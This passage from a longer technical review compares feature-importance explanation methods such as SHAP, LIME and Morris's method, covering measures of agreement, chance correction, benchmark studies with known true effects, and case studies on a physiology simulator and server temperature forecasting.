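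Rank agreement is strict, because a feature that moves by one place counts the same as one that moves by ten. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit when a feature's two ranks are close, and the score in the example would then be 0.56. Measures like this one showed slightly less disagreement in their experiments.

Some studies use the Jaccard index instead of top-k overlap, and it gives lower numbers for the same lists. Two top-ten lists that share eight features have an overlap of 0.8 but a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67.

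### Agreement by chance

Even two random rankings share some of their top features. With d features, their expected top-k overlap is k/d, which rises to 1 when k equals d because both lists then contain everything. In the five-feature example, random rankings would share 60% of their top three features on average and 80% of their top four. A simple correction sets chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

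corrected overlap = (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

If two methods share four of their top five features, the overlap is 0.8. Corrected for chance, the overlap is 0.78 when the model has 50 features but only 0.30 when it has seven.

On the other measures, random rankings average 1/d for rank agreement, 0.5 for pairwise order and zero for Spearman correlation. The correlation between random rankings varies widely when there are few features, however. With seven features, its standard deviation is 0.41, so a correlation of 0.4 for a single prediction is weak evidence that two methods agree.

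The correlation between two rankings of a long list of features can be low even when the top features are stable. In the freight models that Balfaqih and Arief retrained, the SHAP rankings of all 47 features had an average correlation of 0.92 for the linear model but only 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree-based models, even though those two had the most stable top five. Many of the other features had scores near zero, and their order was mostly noise.

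Two rankings can also be highly correlated even when the feature a user cares about has changed rank. In Patel's experiment, rounding ages hardly changed the rankings as a whole, but grouping them into three bands of equal width moved age by at least one place in SHAP's ranking for 80% of people and in LIME's for 62%.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen those methods disagree. All 25 used explanation methods in their daily work, so the 84% describes experienced users rather than data scientists in general.

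The interviews also produced the measures in the table above. Most of the 25 data scientists said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features (21 people), different signs (19) or a different order among the top features (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. But 24 thought the scores were not comparable across methods, so none of the measures uses the size of the scores directly.

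The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use the model's gradients on four data sets. One described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and another described 1,000 German loan applicants with 20. A third contained news articles and the fourth photographs. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the team chose sample sizes large enough that more samples would barely change the explanations, so sampling noise probably caused little of the disagreement.

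For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, the methods agreed somewhat better on the top five features and on the order of pairs than on exact ranks. Krishna and colleagues treated disagreement as non-trivial if less than 75% of the features agreed. Random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, so this is a low bar for top-five overlap. The correlations are more informative. They varied widely, and for 14 of the 15 pairs of methods they were negative for several defendants.

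Some pairs of gradient methods consistently agreed. Vanilla Gradient, which uses the slope at the input, agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points. Gradient times Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, agreed with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies an average slope by the feature's distance from a baseline. Agreement between the two pairs was much weaker. The first pair measures slope and the second measures contribution, which is also how narrow-kernel LIME differs from SHAP.

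Disagreement was sometimes stronger for the loan applicants than for the defendants, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that the larger number of features may be the reason. Part of the difference arises because the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 1/7 to 1/20. In a further test on neural networks, they measured agreement by correlation and pairwise order, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower correlations with the other methods on the largest data set.

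Disagreement also tended to grow with the complexity of the model, and was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors. But the neural networks were slightly less accurate than logistic regression on both data sets, so the comparison does not show what happens when extra complexity improves a model.

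The methods disagreed more on the news articles, where each word was a feature, than on the defendants or the loan applicants. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. LIME's average correlation with the other five methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

LIME and KernelSHAP gave the opposite result on the photographs. Their rankings of the regions in each image had a correlation of 0.90 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Both methods hide regions and observe the model's output, which probably helps them agree, but they can do the same with words, so the number of regions may matter more. The regions came from maps that usually outline a few objects and the background, so there was much less to rank than in a news article. When gradient methods ranked individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

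A second study asked 25 people, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, to choose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option. Some preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had seen such conflicts at work, 12 resolved them with personal rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them.

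### Rankings of a whole model

These comparisons concerned single predictions, whereas Flora and colleagues compared global rankings for their three storm models and their model of freezing roads. On average, two methods shared about six of their top ten features but ranked only two or three in the same position.

Both figures are better than chance. The road model had 30 features, so two random rankings would share 3.3 of their top ten on average. If two lists share six features but order them at random, an average of 0.6 would match in position. The methods therefore agreed on part of the order as well as on the set of features, but they would often differ on the exact rank of the fourth or fifth feature.

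Besides SHAP, LIME, Morris's method and partial dependence, the comparison included permutation importance, which measures a loss of accuracy rather than a change in the model's output. Flora and colleagues note that some disagreement is expected between methods with different purposes. The average of six shared features therefore does not estimate the agreement between any particular pair, such as SHAP and partial dependence.

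Agreement can be much higher when the scores have similar meanings. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) ranked features by their estimated main effects and compared the rankings with SHAP's on five data sets, including bicycle rentals, house prices and diabetes. The average correlation in each of three sets of comparisons was between 0.91 and 0.93. The lowest single correlation was 0.76, with TreeSHAP on the bicycle data.

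Global rankings usually leave out whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, so they can match even when two methods disagree about direction. If one partial dependence curve rises steadily by 10 points with age and another falls steadily by 10, both give age the same importance score.

### SHAP and LIME in recent studies

In *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, Adejoh, Owoh and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect malicious software from 52 measurements of a computer's memory. They explained its predictions for 100 test cases with LIME and a version of SHAP for neural networks. The Jaccard index for the two methods' top ten features averaged 0.65, which corresponds to about eight shared features, compared with about two for random rankings. Over the 100 cases as a whole, both methods ranked the same feature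 first, a measure of the threads that programs had open, and they shared seven of their top eight features.

LIME's instability may explain much of the remaining difference. Adejoh and colleagues repeated each method 20 times and reported a top-ten stability of 0.73 for LIME and 0.89 for SHAP. If these scores are also Jaccard indices, two LIME runs shared between eight and nine of their top ten features, only slightly more than LIME shared with SHAP. They used 1,000 artificial rows per LIME explanation, a fifth of the package's default, so more rows would probably have made LIME more stable.

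This was one model on one data set, and an easy one, since the network was right 99.97% of the time. Any method would easily find a few measurements that clearly separate malicious software from ordinary programs.

Minyeong Kim (2026) compared SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects on three data sets, using logistic regression and three kinds of tree-based model. The correlation between the SHAP and LIME rankings was as high as 0.92 for data on 270 heart patients and as low as −0.47 for census data on 48,842 people. SHAP and partial dependence agreed more consistently, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

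The correlation of −0.47 is surprising because random noise would pull it towards zero, not below. It suggests a systematic difference, perhaps from LIME's bins or from splitting categories such as occupation into many columns. LIME was also unstable when there were many features, and its top three had a Jaccard index of only 0.52 between runs, or about two shared features. Patel's LIME runs on another income model were much more consistent, so the settings probably matter. Until someone repeats the result, it is better to treat it as a warning that agreement on one data set may not extend to another.

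The more consistent agreement between SHAP and partial dependence is easier to explain, because both include a feature's main effect, though they treat interactions differently. Kim recommends using them to check each other, but they share so much of their calculation that agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between less similar methods.

In another experiment, Kim added an artificial feature with a correlation of 0.9 to the heart data, and the feature that SHAP had ranked first fell to seventh. A model trained with the artificial feature may rely on it instead of the original, so SHAP may have described both models correctly.

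Explanations of tree-based models have also disagreed in sign. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of random forests trained on four real data sets, covering heart disease, cervical cancer, income and credit risk. The methods were LIME and a similar surrogate method, three versions of SHAP, and Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in the prediction along each tree's branches. The scores differed notably in size and sign. Differences in size are unsurprising when one method reports slopes and another reports contributions. Differences in sign are more serious for a user, because a feature might appear as a reason for refusing a loan in one explanation and as a reason for granting it in another.

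No pair of methods consistently disagrees most. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of methods by how much they disagreed on each of many models trained on the same data. Some pairs ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the model. Measuring disagreement as the distance between the methods' scores gave a more consistent order within each data set, but the order still differed between data sets.

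### Averages and individuals

Two methods can rank a model's inputs the same way overall but differently for many of the people it assesses. Suppose the model is 3a + 2b, where a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. LIME without bins gives slopes of 3 and 2 for everyone, so it always ranks a first. SHAP multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from its average. For a person with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the SHAP values are 0.3 and 1.6, so b ranks first.

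SHAP ranks b first for exactly one person in three. But the mean absolute SHAP values over everyone are 1.5 for a and 1.0 for b, so SHAP and LIME give the same global ranking. Averaging removes the effect of each person's distance from the mean, which was the only source of disagreement. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* therefore warns that its high correlations between global rankings do not show that local attributions agree.

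Converting the scores to the same quantity can remove this kind of disagreement. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, multiply each LIME slope by the feature's distance from its training average. In the example, this gives 0.3 and 1.6, the same scores as SHAP. The two methods could still differ in a model with curves or interactions.

Conversely, two methods can rank features identically for every individual but differently on average. Suppose both methods give feature A a score of 2 and feature B a score of 1 for 95 patients. For the other five, both give A zero, but the first method gives B a score of 10 and the second gives it 50. The first method's averages are 1.9 for A and 1.45 for B, so A ranks first. The second method's averages are 1.9 for A and 3.45 for B, so B ranks first.

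Averaging also doesn't guarantee agreement on real data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) examined a model with more than 200 features that predicted whether a hospital would admit an emergency patient. LIME gave the most importance to patients' main complaints, SHAP to demographic features such as age, and a third method, DiCE, to the information that staff record when they first assess a patient.

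DiCE finds counterfactuals, which are small changes to an input that would change the model's decision. A feature scores highly if it often appears in them. Mothilal and colleagues found that these scores often ranked features differently from LIME and SHAP on three data sets about incomes and loans. On two of these data sets, changing features outside LIME's or SHAP's top three produced more counterfactuals than changing any of the top three.

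One of their small models shows how this is possible. It outputs yes if 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 is at least 0.5, where each feature is 0 or 1. If all three are 1, the total is 0.6 and the output is yes. x1 has by far the largest weight, but setting the other two features to 0 lowers the total to 0.4 and changes the output to no. A bank customer might be able to change two minor features more easily than the most important one.

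### The lack of benchmarks with Morris's method

None of these studies includes Morris's method, partly because most of them compare explanations of single predictions, which the method does not produce. They therefore give no estimate of how often its rankings match those of SHAP, LIME or partial dependence. Van Stein and colleagues included Morris's method in their tests of global methods but left out SHAP. The method appears more often in engineering and physiological studies.

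Selbæk and Hammer test three of the four methods, partial dependence, SHAP and LIME, along with accumulated local effects, on 13 real data sets and four kinds of model. They measure how well each explanation reproduces the model's predictions, but they don't compare rankings. They turn the explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves' values for a new row, and compare the total with the model's output. SHAP did best on the real data, where features were correlated.

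Morris's method could not be used in this test without changes. The test requires information about how the output varies across a feature's range, but μ* is a single number with no direction.

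## Which rankings are right when the true effects are known

Two methods can agree on a ranking and both be wrong. Katakam (2026) calls agreement between methods a circular test of quality in *AGOP-IxG*, because methods score well for resembling one another. Testing whether a ranking is accurate requires knowing the true effects, so the data usually come from a formula or a simulation.

### Shared errors and different questions

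The Ishigami function is a standard test problem in sensitivity analysis:

f = sin(x1) + 7 sin²(x2) + 0.1 x3⁴ sin(x1)

Each input is uniform between −π and π. x2 alone explains 44% of the output's variance, and x1 alone explains 31%. The mean absolute SHAP value is also larger for x2 (2.23 against 1.88), so x2 should rank first by either measure.

Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, trained models on samples from this function and scored the inputs by partial dependence and by TreeSHAP. Both methods wrongly ranked x1 first for random forests but correctly ranked x2 first for XGBoost, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, so the forests are the likely source of the error. The output rises and falls twice over the range of x2, and a forest that smooths out part of this pattern will underestimate the effect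 of x2. Comparing SHAP with partial dependence would not have revealed the problem, because both were applied to forests with the same flaw.

Two methods can also disagree when neither has made an error. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, applied several methods directly to a formula with five inputs between 0 and 1:

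f = 10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 − 5x5

SHAP, partial dependence and Sobol indices all rank x4 first, followed by x1 and x2, then x3 and finally x5. Morris's method gives the same order on a four-level grid, with scores of 10 for x4, 7.7 for x1 and x2, 6.7 for x3 and 5 for x5. With a very narrow kernel, LIME measures the average absolute slope, which is exactly 10 for each of x1 to x4. It would therefore rank those four inputs equally, which is correct when importance is defined by slope.

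Their other formula produces more disagreement between the methods. It is 0.2x1 − 5x2, plus 10x2 when x3 is positive, with inputs between −1 and 1. Partial dependence ranks x1 first because the effects of x2 and x3 average out to zero, even though x1 accounts for less than 1% of the output's variance.

Marginal and conditional SHAP can also give different answers that are both correct, as a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) shows.

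### The right answer for the data or for the model

The formula used to generate a dataset gives the true effects in the data, but an explanation method only has access to the trained model. If the model has learned something slightly different from the formula, an accurate explanation of the model will not match the formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore tests methods on handcrafted models, whose behaviour is known exactly.

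*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) instead applies SHAP to the process that generated artificial electricity-demand data, and uses the results as the right answers for models trained on that data. It warns that a model may learn different patterns, in which case an accurate explanation of the model could differ from these answers.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines a model that predicts whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One prediction broke a physical rule about groundwater depth, yet SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the four features. The ranking correctly reflected the depth's small effect on the prediction, but an engineer using it to find the cause of the error could easily have ignored the one feature that mattered.

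### One hundred physics equations

In *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, Guilherme Aldeia and Fabrício de França measured how much of a model's error carries over into its explanations. They generated 1,000 noise-free training rows from each of 100 physics equations and trained ten kinds of model on them, from linear regression to neural networks. Two were symbolic regression methods, which search for a formula that fits the data. They tested explainers including SHAP, LIME and Morris's method, but not partial dependence.

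Scores from different explainers have different meanings, so Aldeia and de França did not compare them directly. They applied each explainer to the trained model and to the true equation, then measured the difference between the two sets of scores. Each explainer's own scores on the equation, whether from SHAP or Morris's method, were therefore treated as its right answer. This test cannot show which method is best, because an explainer that returned the same scores for any model or equation would get a perfect result.

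SHAP was among the most robust methods. Its explanations of single predictions had small errors even for complex models, and its top feature usually stayed the same when the input changed slightly. LIME's top feature changed more often, whatever the model. The symbolic models gave the best explanations with every method except LIME, whose errors were similar for all ten kinds of model. Random variation between LIME runs may be the reason, since it would produce errors even if the model matched the equation exactly.

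The results of Morris's method depended more on the model's accuracy than those of the other global methods. This may be because Morris's method often runs the model at the ends of the input ranges, where there is little training data. It was also much faster than SHAP, with a median time for a global explanation of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, depending on the kind of model, compared with 12 to 111 seconds for SHAP.

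One of the measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common:

cos(e, φ) = Σ e(j) φ(j) / √[ Σ e(j)² × Σ φ(j)² ]

Here e(j) is the score of feature j on the true equation and φ(j) is its score on the model. For global explanations, the median cosine similarity was at least 0.99 for SHAP and at least 0.98 for Morris's method with every kind of model. But randomly generated scores also reached 0.8 to 0.9. Global scores are rarely negative, and two lists of positive numbers usually have a high cosine similarity even if their orders differ. In the example function, SHAP and Morris's method rank the four inputs in opposite orders, yet their scores have a cosine similarity of 0.91. Cosine similarity is therefore almost useless for comparing rankings.

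### How the model's accuracy affects the explanation

The more accurate models in the physics test generally had better explanations. The symbolic methods had the best accuracy and the best explanations, partly because at least one of them found the exact equation in about 42% of the problems, and a model identical to the true equation has the right explanation by definition.

Aldeia and de França also tried four harder problems. In one, the output was 6.87 + 11 cos(7.23x³), and the data included four other inputs that had no effect. None of the models they reported on predicted it well. One symbolic method produced a long sum of cosines that used all five inputs, so explanations of that model gave credit to irrelevant inputs. SHAP's explanations of it had a cosine similarity of −0.48 with SHAP's explanations of the true formula. The failure is visible in this measure here because SHAP scores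 for single predictions can be negative.

Even models that predict well can differ in which inputs they use. In another of Vannucci's experiments, the outcome was 3x1 + 3x2 plus noise, and x3 was a noisy copy of x1 that did not appear in the formula. When x1 and x2 were independent, the mean absolute TreeSHAP value of x3 was 0.31 for a random forest and 0.06 for XGBoost. A random forest considers a random subset of the inputs at each split, so it sometimes uses x3 because x1 is unavailable. The higher score may therefore correctly describe how much the forest uses x3, even though x3 is not in the formula.

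### A simulated steel furnace

Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, compared explanations with the true slopes in a chemical simulation of an electric arc furnace, which makes steel by melting metal with an electric arc. The inputs included arc power, oxygen flow and carbon injection rate, and the output was the proportion of carbon in the steel. Software calculated the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input, for about 10,000 simulated batches.

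They trained models on these data after adding different amounts of random noise, then explained the predictions for noise-free batches that the models had not seen. They repeated the test on a toy function of two inputs, made up of squares, a product and linear terms. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested the model's own gradient, a smoothed gradient averaged over ten neighbouring rows, and a local version of accumulated local effects. The scoring had three steps:

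1. Multiply each feature's score by the feature's value, and do the same with the true gradient.
2. Rescale both lists so that the lowest number in each row is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Average the squared differences between the lists and subtract the result from 1.

A perfect explanation scores 1. Explanations of meaningless data scored about 0.55 on the toy function. That baseline does not apply to the furnace, because random scores tend to do better on this measure when there are more than two features.

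The smoothed gradients and accumulated local effects did well when the model fitted the data well, and their scores fell as noise made the model less accurate. Linear regression could not represent the curves in the toy function, so its explanations were poor too. The one exception was on the furnace data, where a little noise improved the gradient-based explanations of LightGBM, a model built from decision trees. Kantz and colleagues suggest that the noise smoothed the gradients.

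SHAP and LIME did badly on both problems, even without noise. Kantz and colleagues concluded that neither is suitable for showing how sensitive the output is to each input, but they acknowledged that their scoring favours methods that measure slopes.

### Is a gradient a fair test of SHAP?

Step 1 of the scoring is a problem for SHAP because it multiplies each SHAP value by the feature's value. That would turn a slope into something like a contribution, but a SHAP value is already a contribution, so the step counts the feature's value twice.

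Take the model 3a + 2b, where both features are uniform between −1 and 1, and the row a = −1, b = 1.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient times value | −3 | 2 |
| SHAP value | −3 | 2 |
| SHAP value times value | 3 | 2 |

The SHAP values match the target exactly until step 1 turns −3 into 3, which reverses the order of the features. With only two features, step 2 always turns one score into 0 and the other into 1, so a row gets full marks if the order is right and zero if it is wrong, as it is here.

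Exact SHAP values for this model would score 0.5 over all rows, no better than chance. Changing the signs of both a and b reverses the true order but not the order of the multiplied SHAP values, so each row that SHAP ranks correctly is matched by one that it ranks incorrectly. A similar argument applies to a function made only of squares and products. The toy function mixes both kinds of term, so even exact SHAP values would probably score close to chance on it.

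LIME has the same problem with its default bins, because its coefficient for a low value of feature a is also negative. Without bins, its coefficients are slopes, so multiplying them by the features' values would be reasonable.

Many of the furnace's inputs, such as arc power, are never negative, so the extra multiplication does not change the signs of their SHAP values. But SHAP measures contribution, not slope, so the furnace study does not test how well SHAP explains why a batch differed from the average.

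### Tests with irrelevant features

Katakam compared SHAP and LIME on three artificial classification problems. Each had 20 features, five or six of which affected the class that a neural network learned to predict. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the explanations and the true scores for single predictions.

| Problem | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.70 |
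| Curves and products | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Mostly products | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The correlations for the linear problem understate how well the explanations ranked the features, because 15 features had a true score of zero and so tied for last place. An explanation that ranked the other five perfectly but gave these 15 slightly different scores would have a correlation of only 0.76.

In the linear problem, the true score was the size of the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is also how SHAP scores a linear model. In the other two problems, it was the slope times the feature's value, which can differ greatly from the SHAP value. Suppose a formula contains x², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When x is 1, the slope times the value is 2, but the SHAP value is 0 because x² equals its average of 1.

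This definition favours Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, which also multiplies a kind of slope by the feature's distance from its average. AGOP-IxG had the highest correlation in all three problems. The comparison between SHAP and LIME is more informative because neither method calculates the target directly. LIME's sharp decline is expected, because it fits a straight line to products of features.

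Katakam also tested global rankings on real data about incomes and credit-card defaults, where the true effects are unknown. He replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. A good ranking should produce a large loss, because its top features contribute most to the model's accuracy. The results for all five methods were within about 2.5% of one another on both data sets, although their explanations of single predictions had differed widely in accuracy on the artificial problems.

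## Agreement in sensor and physiological models

Nobody knows the true ranking of the inputs for a patient monitor or a cooling system, but physics and physiology can rule out some rankings. If a method finds that the oxygen a healthy person inhales has no influence on their blood oxygen, the analysis contains an error. Such checks are valuable because sensor and patient data cause problems that are rarer in a table of loan applicants.

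### What is different about sensor data

*Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* (Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 studies of devices such as smartwatches. It describes the data as detailed, personal and recorded in changing real-world conditions, often with several kinds of signal from one device.

These signals can overlap. Mean arterial pressure, for example, is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the gap between systolic and diastolic, so a patient at 120 over 80 has a mean of about 93. If a data set includes all three as separate columns, a method that varies them separately can give this patient a mean pressure of 130, which is impossible because it is above the systolic pressure.

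Forecasting models often use several past readings of one signal, called lags, as separate features. Suppose a room's last two temperatures were 21.1 °C and then 21.2 °C. One model predicts that the temperature will stay at 21.2 °C. Another continues the trend by doubling the latest reading and subtracting the one before, which gives 21.3 °C. The predictions are almost the same, but the earlier reading has no influence in the first model and half the weight of the latest reading in the second. A ranking of lags may therefore reflect the choice of model more than the room. Varying the lags separately also creates jumps that never happen. If a method replaces the earlier reading with 27 °C from a warmer day, the second model predicts 15.4 °C.

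Repeated measurements of the same person make a data set look larger than it is. If 20 people each wear a watch for 500 minutes, with one row per minute, the data have 10,000 rows but at most 20 different ages. A model can learn to recognise each person by age and resting heart rate, and it will then look accurate if a random split puts some of each person's rows in the test set. SHAP may rank age near the top, which describes the model correctly, but the model and its ranking may be useless for new people. Holding out all of a person's rows together tests the model more fairly, and resampling people instead of rows gives a fairer estimate of how uncertain the ranks are.

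An analyst can guard against these problems by comparing the results with what is already known about the system. In the arc furnace study, software could calculate the exact slope for every input, but the check is usually cruder, such as whether an effect has the right sign or whether a feature that must matter appears in the ranking.

### Morris and SHAP on a simulated body

*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (October 2026), by Santino Nanini and colleagues, compares Morris's method with SHAP, which the benchmark studies did not do. It examines Pulse, an open-source program that simulates an adult body. Researchers use Pulse to generate artificial patients for training machine-learning models, but its maintainers say they have never done a formal sensitivity analysis.

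Nanini and colleagues varied seven inputs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, breathing rate, tidal volume (the size of each breath), the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas, and the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. They recorded six outputs: heart rate, mean arterial pressure, delivered tidal volume, blood oxygen saturation, and the pressures of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the arteries.

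They repeated the analysis in eight settings, covering healthy lungs and three severities of acute respiratory distress syndrome, each with a male and a female body. Every setting used the same 20 Morris trajectories of eight runs each, for 160 runs per setting and 1,280 in total. Because the trajectories were the same, differences between settings don't come from random sampling.

Software then flagged every run that failed, gave a physiologically implausible result or did not settle to a steady state. That left 663 clean runs. The Morris scores use an elementary effect only if the runs at both ends of the step were clean, which was true of 454 of the 1,120 steps.

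Much of the ranking is what a doctor would expect. The starting heart rate had the most influence on the heart rate that Pulse produced, and inhaled oxygen had the most influence on arterial oxygen in mild and moderate disease. More surprisingly, systolic pressure ranked first for mean arterial pressure in all eight settings. By the usual formula, moving systolic pressure from 90 to 120 should change the mean by only 10, while moving diastolic pressure from 60 to 80 should change it by 13.3. Pulse uses the two pressures only as starting values and then lets the simulated body settle, so the formula need not hold. A mismatch like this is a reason to examine the simulator before rejecting the ranking.

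To compare SHAP with Morris's method, Nanini and colleagues trained a random forest for each output on the 663 clean runs pooled from all settings, with sex and disease severity as extra features. They explained the forests with TreeSHAP, ranked the seven inputs, and compared the top three with those from Morris's method. They did this once per output with the settings pooled, and separately for each of the 48 combinations of setting and output. The last column of the table shows the average agreement expected between two random rankings of seven inputs.

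| Comparison | Result | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: places in the top three that match | 17 of 18 | 7.7 of 18 |
| Separate: all three inputs match | 23 of 48 | 1.4 of 48 |
| Separate: at least two inputs match | 44 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

In the pooled comparison, the only mismatch was one input for arterial oxygen. In the separate comparisons, the average top-three overlap was between 0.77 and 0.80, or about 0.6 after correction for chance. The order within the top three does not affect these figures.

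### Why the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Nanini and colleagues write that the two methods "answer different questions". Morris's method tests the simulator directly. SHAP, as they used it, explains a random forest trained on a fixed set of simulator runs, so it would reproduce any errors in the forest's approximation of the simulator. They therefore treat the Morris ranking as the main result and SHAP as a secondary check. SHAP is not an independent replication here, because both analyses use the same simulations.

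The simulator also makes agreement easy. The top three of its seven inputs accounted for a median of 93% of the total μ*, compared with 43% if all seven were equally influential. The other four averaged less than 2% each, so almost any method that can detect a strong effect would pick out the same three. Agreement is harder for blood gases in severe disease, where the top three accounted for only 66% to 73% of the total. The other four then averaged 7% to 9% each, so one of them can more easily take third place.

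The 48 comparisons are not independent. Pulse calculates oxygen saturation from other blood-gas values, so some of the outputs are closely linked. The SHAP rankings also hardly varied between settings. For three of the six outputs, SHAP gave the same top three inputs in all eight settings. Across all 48 combinations, it produced only nine different top-three sets, compared with 25 for Morris's method. Nanini and colleagues therefore call the agreement in separate settings "partly mechanical". When one ranking stays almost constant, the comparison mainly measures how often the other happens to match it.

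Repeated measurements are a problem for the forests too. Consecutive runs in a Morris trajectory differ in only one input, so they are similar in the way that two readings taken a minute apart from one patient are. When Nanini and colleagues tested the forests on single runs left out of training, the forests explained 96% of the variation in oxygen saturation. This fell to 87% when they left out whole trajectories. The figure hardly changed for heart rate, which depends mostly on one input. The forests are therefore good enough for a rough ranking, but less reliable for blood gases than the first test suggests.

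### Missing runs

The flags removed some kinds of run far more often than others. In the moderately ill male body, 144 of the 160 runs were clean, but in the healthy female body only 42 were. In healthy lungs, the delivered tidal volume often kept oscillating, and very high oxygen settings could push arterial oxygen above the limit Nanini and colleagues set for plausible values.

Excluding flagged runs affected inhaled oxygen most. Its four levels were 21%, 47%, 74% and 100%, so every Morris step went between 21% and 74% or between 47% and 100%. In three of the eight settings, every one of these steps had a flagged run at one end or the other, so inhaled oxygen had no score. When Nanini and colleagues repeated the analysis and included the runs flagged only because they had not settled, inhaled oxygen had a score in all three settings and ranked first for both arterial oxygen and oxygen saturation.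 Anyone who had read the missing score as a low one would have discarded the most important input for those outputs. Someone who knows the physiology would notice this mistake immediately, but SHAP could not have revealed it reliably, because the forests were trained on the same 663 runs.

Other scores are based on few elementary effects. Each should average 20, but the median for inputs in the top three was seven. Of the 144 scores for top-three inputs, 25 came from three effects or fewer, including nine from a single effect, and five of those nine put an input in first place. With only one effect, σ is automatically zero, so the input looks perfectly linear whether or not it is.

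The first-ranked input was more reliable than the rest of the top three. In 30 of the 48 combinations, the same inputs had scores before and after including the unsettled runs. The first-ranked input stayed the same in all 30, but the top three inputs stayed the same in only 19, and their order in 15. Using new trajectories had a similar effect. In a test of one setting, the first-ranked input stayed the same for all six outputs, the top three for four, and their order for three.

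Morris's method reproduced its own top three in 63% of cases when the choice of runs changed, while SHAP's top three matched Morris's completely in 48%. The two percentages cover different combinations, so they aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that much of the mismatch with SHAP could come from instability in the Morris scores, and that forcing the two methods to agree on third place would be pointless.

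### Temperatures in a data centre

*A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting* (Hriez, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a model whose features are all lagged values of one signal. The model forecasts air temperature at the inlet and outlet of a server. A statistical method makes a first forecast, and a small neural network then uses that method's ten most recent errors to predict the error in the new forecast. SHAP and LIME are applied only to this correction, so they show how the network uses past errors but not what the complete forecast depends on.

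The temperatures came from a fluid-dynamics simulation of a server room. Hriez compared four methods: SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and integrated gradients. The nine scenarios combined three room temperatures with three increases in the servers' workload, and each had two sensors, which gave 18 comparisons. For LIME, Hriez averaged the absolute coefficients over 50 rows.

SHAP, permutation importance and integrated gradients gave nearly the same rankings, with Spearman correlations of 0.88 to 1.0 for the inlet and perfect agreement in seven of the nine outlet scenarios. LIME's correlations with the other three ranged from 0.44 to 0.91. With ten features, the correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of 0.33, so LIME's lowest correlations are weak evidence of agreement.

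High agreement between the first three methods is less impressive for lags than for unrelated features, because lags have a natural order. Recent errors usually matter more than old ones, and Hriez found that the four most recent had most of the influence. If a method ranked the second-newest error first, the third-newest second, the newest third and the rest from newer to older, its ranking would have a correlation of 0.96 with a newest-to-oldest ranking guessed without seeing the model.

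LIME's correlations were lower because it ranked the newest error last in every scenario, although the other methods usually ranked it near the top. Hriez had rescaled each method's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, so LIME's score of zero for the newest error means only that it ranked last.

This one feature can account for almost all of the disagreement. Suppose LIME orders the errors exactly as SHAP does, except that it puts the newest error in joint last place with the oldest. The correlation then depends only on where SHAP ranks the newest error:

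| SHAP's rank for the newest error | Spearman correlation between SHAP and LIME |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.91 |

All five values appear in Hriez's results. For example, at the outlet in a 24 °C room, the other methods ranked the newest error first in two scenarios and second in the third. LIME's correlations with them ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. LIME therefore seems to have agreed with the other methods on nearly every input except the newest error.

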